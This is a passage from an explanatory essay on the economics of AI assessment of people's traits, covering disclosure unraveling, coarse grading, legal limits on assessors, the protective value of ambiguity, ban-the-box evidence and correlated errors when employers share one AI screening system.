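If applicants can choose between a human and an AI interviewer and firms ignore that choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better, and firms hire more people, including more bad matches. Once firms take the choice into account, it becomes evidence about each applicant, and weaker applicants do worse than if they had never had a choice. In the simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

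Jabarian and Henkel's experiment suggests that asking for a human interviewer is a sign of a stronger applicant, whereas unraveling would make it look suspicious. They report that 78% of applicants with a choice picked the AI, and that those with lower test scores seemed more likely to pick it. Suppose half the applicants are strong, and 70% of strong applicants and 86% of weak ones choose the AI. An applicant who asks for a human then has a 68% chance of being strong, compared with 45% for one who chooses the AI. Weak applicants who realized this would start asking for a human too, which would make the choice less informative. If AI interviewers became much better at recognizing ability, strong applicants would have more reason to choose them, and asking for a human could start to look like an attempt to hide low ability.

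How much a request for a human reveals about an applicant also depends on when they make it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Some offer a human option from the start, and some offer human review after a rejection. Applicants who ask for a human at the start reveal something to the employer before it has assessed them. An appeal comes after the AI has read the applicant, so it protects them from mistakes but not from being read.

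Job seekers can also refuse by not applying. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, participation was about a quarter lower when people were told that AI did the matching than when they were told that humans did it or were told nothing about who did it. Employers can't hold a refusal against people who never apply, but those people also give up their chance at the job.

### Pacts and vague grades

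In some places, people do still withhold information. Students at several leading American business schools have agreed not to show recruiters their grades, a practice examined in *Grade Non-Disclosure*. Such a pact is easiest to make before anyone knows their grades. In the 0-to-100 example, a student who doesn't know where they will rank expects 50 with or without disclosure, so a cautious student prefers the pact, which makes the 50 certain. The pact is harder to keep once grades are known, because a student who scored 95 would gain 45 points by breaking it.

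A pact not to disclose is probably easier to maintain at a top business school because classmates know each other and can shun anyone who breaks it, and because recruiters already think well of everyone the school admits. If its students all score between 80 and 100, recruiters value a silent one at 90, and even the best student gains only 10 points by disclosing. Job seekers in general lack both advantages, since they are mostly strangers and vary widely. Many also have a fair idea of how they would score before anyone could propose a pact.

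Vague reporting can survive too. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) ask why many certifiers measure quality precisely but report only that a product passed. In their model, the certifier wants the public to be as well informed as possible, but each applicant bears a cost to be certified. The table shows their example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a cost of 40.

| What the certifier reports | Who applies | Public's valuation of those who don't | Typical error in the public's estimates |
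|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 50 | 29 |
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 40 | 21 |
| A pass at 50 | 50 and above | 25 | 14 |
| A pass at 40, exact scores from 80 | 40 and above | 20 | 10 |

Someone with a score of 55 won't pay 40 to have the public learn their exact score, but they will pay for a grade that only places them in a group averaging 75. The vaguer grade attracts so many more people that the public ends up better informed. It keeps exact scores private for people who pass, but people who don't apply do worse, because the public now values them at 25 or 20 instead of 40.

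The certifier also has to keep the exact scores confidential. If people who passed could show their scores, the person with 100 would show it to avoid being taken for a 75, and the next-highest scorers would follow in turn. Peppet mentions a proposal based on the same principle, in which presidents would keep encrypted diaries that even they couldn't open during their lifetimes. The public would have no reason to suspect a president for not releasing a diary that the president couldn't open.

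Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect precise grades when the certifier doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, they found only five that gave exact grades or more than a few levels. By contrast, all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades, though they note that governments may prefer to require labels for things that are easy to measure. AI that reads people from data it already has resembles a mandatory label, because its operator doesn't have to persuade anyone to take part and so has little reason to be vague.

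### Rules for the people who ask

A "don't ask" rule, one of three kinds of legal limit that Peppet compares, stops an employer from requesting information but leaves applicants free to volunteer it. One of his students was frustrated to learn that a classmate was telling every interviewer, without being asked, that she didn't want children in the next five years. Other women now had to worry about what their silence implied.

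A "don't tell" rule stops people from volunteering information. American law forbids banks to publicize their examination results because customers would otherwise abandon every bank that didn't. Peppet thinks applying such a rule to ordinary people would be unconstitutional in the United States, since it would restrict what they may say about themselves. People also find indirect ways to share information. For example, colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances can still admit more early applicants, who are less likely to need aid.

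A "don't use" rule forbids decision-makers to act on the information, however they got it. In the 0-to-100 example, employers would have to treat everyone as a 50, so nobody would gain by disclosing. The rule must also forbid penalizing people for staying silent, as when an American judge tells jurors not to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. Peppet considers these rules the best protection against unraveling, but warns that they are hard to pass and enforce, and paternalistic because they override people who want to share.

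Existing laws differ a good deal in whether they restrict the assessor in this way.

| Law, as originally adopted | What it restricts | Can people still gain by agreeing to be read? |
|---|---|---|
| US Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) | Most private employers may not request, accept or use lie-detector results | No |
| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (2008) | Employers and health insurers may not use genetic information | No, but life insurance is outside the act |
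| EU AI Act (2024), emotion recognition | Nobody may use AI to infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | No |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Providers and employers must meet duties such as human oversight | Yes |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (2019) | Employers need consent before AI analyzes a video interview | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers must audit automated hiring tools for bias and notify candidates | Yes |

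The polygraph law is a thorough restriction. Employers may not punish anyone for refusing a test, and they may not accept a favorable result from an applicant, so an honest applicant can't get ahead by volunteering one. The law also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty. It might therefore apply to an AI system that scores honesty from an interview, but Congress wrote it long before such systems existed.

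An Illinois employer may not use AI to analyze a video interview without the applicant's agreement, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer another kind of interview. New York City's law lets candidates request an alternative process but doesn't require employers to provide one. Both laws require employers to tell applicants that AI will assess them, but an applicant who objects may be dropped from consideration.

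The EU's ban on emotion recognition restricts the assessor, but it is narrow. The AI Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so a system that estimates conscientiousness from written messages appears to fall outside the ban. Hiring systems of that kind come under the act's rules for high-risk AI, which let employers use them under certain conditions. Those rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

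Even a well-enforced "don't use" rule might not help the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a law bans the free, perfect reading in the two-type example. If high types go back to proving themselves through education, each of them loses 0.5 and low types gain nothing. Low types gain only if the market pools, meaning employers pay both types the same wage. Employers responded to the bans on credit checks by asking for more education and experience, which suggests the first outcome.

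A ban is more likely to work for genetic risk than for ability or reliability, because people have few other ways to prove that they carry no dangerous gene. The obvious substitute is family medical history, which the 2008 act also covers. People can demonstrate ability and reliability in many other ways, including degrees, work histories and unpaid trial periods, and employers could still use these if a law banned AI readings of those traits.

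## What ambiguity about people protects

A ban on using AI to read people's traits is worth having only if people benefit when others don't know those traits. *Protective ambiguity* refers to these benefits. Uncertainty about traits can help people insure each other, give them a reason to work hard, let them hint at something without openly asking, and make it easier to live as equals or start again after a mistake. But it also harms people whom others underestimate, because an employer who knows little about an applicant may judge the applicant by their group.

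### Insurance

Suppose 1,000 people each have $100,000, and one in ten will develop an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. If nobody can tell who will fall ill, an insurer can offer everyone full cover for $5,000 each (ignoring its own expenses), and everyone ends up with $95,000.

Now suppose an accurate test reveals who will fall ill before anyone has bought insurance. The 900 healthy people don't need cover and keep their $100,000. An insurer would charge the other 100 the full $50,000, so they end up with $50,000 each. The average is still $95,000, but before the test each person faces a 10% chance of losing half their wealth. Economists often assume that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. On that assumption, the gamble is only as good as a certain $93,300, so each person would pay up to about $1,700 to prevent the test.

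Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that cautious people who are about to trade would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future. Once the news is out, they can no longer share the risk, so some win and others lose. People who have already traded don't have this reason to avoid the news. In the example, people who buy insurance first can take the test afterwards and lose nothing.

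A woman who learns from a genetic test that she carries a harmful BRCA1 variant, which raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, may have to pay more for life insurance. But she can also have more frequent scans or preventive surgery. Hirshleifer accepts that people have less reason to avoid information they can put to productive use. In the insurance example, if people who know they will fall ill can get early treatment for less than about $40,000, everyone is better off with the test, even though it makes insurance impossible.

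*The Two Faces of Information* combines these effects in one model, in which public information helps people protect themselves but weakens insurance markets. When insurance markets protect people better than they can protect themselves, even free and precise information makes society worse off.

Ambiguity protects the insurance pool only if customers know as little about their own risk as the insurer does. If people can test themselves in secret, the healthy ones stop paying $5,000 for cover they won't need, and the premium rises towards $50,000. The careful drivers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model have to accept partial cover because drivers know their own risk and insurers don't. If insurers could see a reading of each driver's risk, the careful ones would get full cover at a fair price.

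Low ability is a risk too, but nobody sells insurance against it, and pooled wages are a rough substitute. In the two-type example with 40% high types, average pay is 1.4 whether employers pool workers or read them perfectly. But to a cautious person who didn't know their own type, being read would be worth only as much as a guaranteed wage of 1.32. Most adults already have some idea of how able they are, so pooling mainly insures the young. Taxes and public benefits can also spread the risk, even when employers know each worker's ability.

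### A reason to work hard

Bengt Holmström's 1982 career-concerns model explains why people on fixed salaries might work hard. Employers in the model can't see a manager's ability, so they judge it from output, which also depends on effort and luck. Extra effort this year makes a manager look more able and raises their pay next year. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. But a manager who slacked off would look less able than they are, so managers keep working.

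If employers already know the manager's ability, output can't change their opinion of it, and this incentive disappears. In a two-year example, suppose ability and luck affect output equally. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output and effort costs the manager half its square, so the manager and employer together gain the most when effort is 1. The manager cares as much about next year's pay as this year's.

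| Correlation of AI reading with ability | Manager's effort in the first year |
|---|---|
| No reading | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 |

AI readings about as accurate as most of today's would weaken this incentive only moderately, but near-perfect ones would remove most of it. Even without AI, effort in Holmström's model falls over a career as employers learn how able someone is, unless ability keeps changing.

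Employers could respond by paying for effort directly. Once they know a manager's ability, differences in output come only from effort and luck, so output becomes a better measure of effort. In the example, a bonus for beating expectations would have half as much random variance as before, and employers could make it larger. The lost incentive is therefore most serious in jobs such as research, where employers can recognize good work but can't define it well enough to put in a contract. An AI system that read years of work messages might detect effort in these jobs too, but then people would work hard because it was monitoring them.

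### Deniability

Uncertainty about what people want can also be useful. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) ask why people so often hint at things they could say outright. Their main example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose the bribe costs $50, a ticket costs $200 and an arrest is as bad as losing $2,000. If half of all officers are honest, an open offer costs the driver $1,025 on average, while saying nothing costs $200.

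A hint costs only $125 on average, as long as corrupt officers understand it and honest ones can't prove what it meant. If both kinds of officer were equally likely to act on any given wording, either silence or an open offer would always be at least as good as a hint.

A romantic approach to a friend has the same structure, but the penalty is awkwardness. Pinker and colleagues argue that people expect different things from friends, lovers, trading partners and bosses, so an unwelcome proposal can upset the existing relationship. Suppose someone attracted to a friend thinks there is a 20% chance the friend feels the same. They value a romance at 10 and an awkward refusal at -5. An interested friend picks up a hint nine times in ten, and an uninterested one can ignore it without any harm.

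| What the person does or what AI reveals | Payoff if interest is mutual | Payoff if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks directly | 10 | −5 | −2 |
| Hints | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| AI privately tells them how the friend feels | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| AI openly tells both how the other feels | 10 | −5 | −2 |

Having an AI privately read whether a friend is attracted to you works slightly better for you than dropping a hint, but the friend can no longer keep their feelings to themselves. Doing the reading openly is as risky as asking directly, and it also reveals attractions that nobody planned to mention. Some dating apps avoid both problems by revealing interest only when it is mutual, and an AI system could do the same.

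Private and open readings differ in whether they create what Pinker and colleagues call *common knowledge*. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both probably understand what he meant. But she may wonder whether he thinks she missed the point, and he may wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal. This uncertainty lets them carry on as friends. If he had openly asked for sex, neither could pretend he had meant something else.

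Lee and Pinker (2010) tested these ideas in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* by having 31 Harvard students judge fictional conversations. All but one said an officer would be 100% certain what an open bribe meant. For a thinly veiled bribe, the most common answer was 99%. In a story about a sexual advance, students generally thought vaguer wording would make it easier for the pair to go back to normal.

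The theory predicted that a hint would become less certain as people passed it on, but students expected a friend who heard about the advance secondhand to be more certain of its meaning than the woman who received it. The experiment also measured what people think fictional characters would believe, which may differ from how people actually behave. If the gap between 99% and 100% certainty matters as much as the answers suggest, people could still pretend not to know each other's feelings after a reading by an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, but they would find it much harder if everyone considered the AI infallible.

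Deniability also protects people with bad intentions. A gangster can threaten a shopkeeper, or a boss can proposition an employee, in words that would prove nothing in court. *Communication and deniability* lists bribery and sexual innuendo among the classic uses of indirect speech. Reading intentions accurately would help the shopkeeper and the employee, but it would also expose the hypothetical speaker in *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025), who calls an election result "interesting" instead of "amazing" until she knows what her listener thinks. She has a much stronger claim to deniability than the gangster does, so a rule against reading intentions might need exceptions for threats and harassment.

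### Equal standing and second chances

In *Toward More Direct Signals*, Hanson suggests going beyond existing records by requiring everyone to take health tests and annual tests of intelligence or knowledge, then publishing the results. Making a test compulsory can remove the insult of asking for it. For example, he says few new fathers request a paternity test because of what the request would signal to the mother. Testing every newborn would avoid that problem.

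One reader objected that groups keep their rankings vague on purpose. According to this reader, a group is most stable when everyone knows who is at the top and bottom, while those in between can treat each other as equals. People in the middle then have less reason to sabotage each other or compete over small differences. The reader was relying on memory and gave no source, so this claim is better treated as a hypothesis.

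The mechanism is at least plausible. Suppose ten colleagues have scores one point apart. If the scores are public, anyone in the middle who improves by a point and a half visibly overtakes someone. The same improvement changes nobody's known rank if people know only who is first and last. After Norway's tax records went online, the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew, which also suggests that precise comparisons can hurt, although income is not the same as ability.

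Hanson mocks this kind of resistance in *The Contra Counting Coalition Values Variety*, a parable about herders who don't want anyone to count their animals. They object that size isn't everything, that counts can be wrong and that thieves might use the counts. Some of those objections are reasonable when applied to people. But without official scores, people still rank each other by accent, clothes and connections. An accurate measurement would help those who seem less able than they are by these cues.

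Ambiguity also gives people second chances. A person who stole at 19 but is honest at 35 can start again among people who don't know about the theft. An AI score based on old conduct would take away that chance, while an accurate reading of their present honesty would show that they can be trusted now. But secrecy passes the risk to others. Someone starting a relationship with a person who used to be violent has a strong reason to want to know, even if that person has probably changed.

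### When employers have to guess

American "ban the box" laws are meant to give people with criminal records a second chance by stopping employers from asking about records until late in the hiring process. Supporters also hoped the laws would help black men, who are more likely to have a record. But an employer who can't ask may instead guess from an applicant's race whether they have a record. Economists call judging someone by beliefs about their group *statistical discrimination*.

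Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively black or white. Employers that asked about records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without.

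Before "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, white applicants to employers that asked got 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Doleac and Hansen (2018) report in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* that black applicants with records got more callbacks than before and black applicants without records got fewer. White applicants with records gained the most, because employers seemed to assume they had none.

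Agan and Starr think employers overestimated racial differences in conviction rates, and another result supports this. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that having a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Employers who were guessing rationally would therefore have paid attention to the certificate, yet they called back applicants with a GED no less often than those with an ordinary diploma.

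The experiment couldn't measure employment because its applicants were fictitious. Doleac and Hansen used American survey data from 2004 to 2014 to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. Among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, they found that the laws reduced black men's chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The estimate for Hispanic men was a 2.3-point fall, which was only marginally significant. The effects were larger when unemployment was high, presumably because employers with many applicants can reject whole groups and still fill their jobs.

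Later work has cast doubt on these employment effects. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected mistakes in the record of which laws applied and found that the effect remained in the survey Doleac and Hansen mainly used, but not in a much larger survey where it should have been easier to detect. The paper could not fully explain the disagreement. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to years when the laws spread rapidly and found no consistent relationship with employment among less educated men of any race. They speculate that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records.

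The National Employment Law Project, a campaign group, argued in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* that critics were blaming the reform for discrimination by employers. Employers are responsible for their own discrimination, but lawmakers still have to anticipate how employers will respond. There is fairly strong evidence that some employers used race to guess at the criminal records they could no longer see, but it is much less certain that fewer black men ended up with jobs as a result.

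There is also evidence from employers that gained information. According to Doleac and Hansen, Abigail Wozniak found in 2015 that black employment rose by 7–30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest effects among low-skilled black men. Wozniak compared places and periods with different rules on testing. The tests seem to have let black workers who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have suspected them, though many people had expected testing to hurt black workers.

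More information doesn't always help disadvantaged groups. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a national company that introduced personality tests for job applicants. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the tests didn't change the racial makeup of hires, and the company chose more productive workers. Managers had probably already assumed about the same gap that the tests showed. Suppose one group averages 5 points lower on a test. The test helps that group if managers had assumed a 10-point gap and hurts it if they had assumed no gap. It is therefore too general to say, as Doleac did to UVA Today in *Unintended Consequences*, that more information about applicants increases minority hiring.

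Better information may still help people with criminal records more than secrecy does. About two-thirds of people released from American prisons are arrested again within three years, so an employer who knows only that someone was recently released might put their chance of avoiding arrest at one in three. A favorable result from a reading with 80% accuracy would raise that chance to two in three, by the same arithmetic as for persistence in applicants without degrees. No current system is known to be this accurate, and a person's chance of arrest also depends on where police look for crime.

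### Who gains from an accurate reading

Suppose high types make up 80% of one group of workers and 40% of another. High types produce 2 and low types 1. Employers know these percentages but can't tell which workers are high types, so they pay everyone their group's average output.

| Worker | Pay based on group average | Pay after a perfect reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High type, group with 80% high types | 1.8 | 2 | +0.2 |
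| Low type, same group | 1.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| High type, group with 40% high types | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Low type, same group | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

High types from the weaker group gain most from the reading, and low types from the stronger group lose most. If employers' beliefs about each group are accurate, average pay in each group doesn't change. But if employers wrongly believe that only 20% of the weaker group are high types, a perfect reading raises that group's average pay from 1.2 to 1.4. This is a realistic possibility, given the exaggerated beliefs in Agan and Starr's experiment.

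If only one employer can read workers accurately, it may keep most of the gain. It can hire high types from the weaker group for slightly more than the 1.4 they get elsewhere and make a profit of almost 0.6 on each. Workers benefit fully only when other employers can read them too and compete for them.

Hirshleifer found a similar gap between the value of private and public knowledge. In one of his examples, each person has claims to 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. If only one person learns that the year will be good, they can trade their bad-year claims, which they know are worthless, for more good-year claims and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it, prices adjust and everyone still gets 200. A company might therefore spend too much on reading people, as firms can in Kurlat and Scheuer's model.

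### When every employer makes the same mistake

Even an accurate system misjudges some people, and these errors are more serious when every employer uses the same system. Suppose a worker applies to ten employers, and each assessment correctly classifies 90% of high types and 90% of low types.

| | Ten independent assessments | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employers that reject a high type | 1 | 1 |
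| High types rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Low types accepted by at least one | 65% | 10% |

Independent assessments and a shared system are equally accurate on average, but under the shared system all ten employers reject the same tenth of high types. When employers assess independently, a misjudged worker can try the next one. If even one of the ten employers made its own assessment, the share of high types rejected everywhere would fall from 10% to 1%.

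Independent mistakes also give low types second chances, so employers may prefer the shared system. Human judgments are also far from independent because many employers share prejudices, so the middle column makes the old system look more forgiving than it is. But AI could make errors more uniform. For example, most Fortune 100 companies use Avery and colleagues' interview-scoring tool.

A shared error can also persist, because employers never see how the people they reject would have performed. The system's published accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because it could be 90% whether the system misjudges different people at each employer or the same people at all of them.

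In the two-type example, suppose 40% of workers are high types and employers replace degrees with a reading that is 90% accurate. They would pay 1.86 to workers classified as high types and 1.07 to the rest. High types would get about 1.78 on average, more than the 1.5 they net by earning a degree. But a misclassified high type would get 1.07 from every employer. If employers still considered degrees, that person could earn one and net 1.5, as under the old system.

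Another way to correct the error is to offer a second assessment that uses different evidence or a different method. Running the same system again on the same data would probably repeat the mistake. Suppose everyone classified as a low type can take an independent assessment that is also 90% accurate. A favorable result would cancel the unfavorable one, so employers would pay that person 1.4, as if they had no information. The misclassified worker would need a favorable result from a third such assessment to get 1.86.
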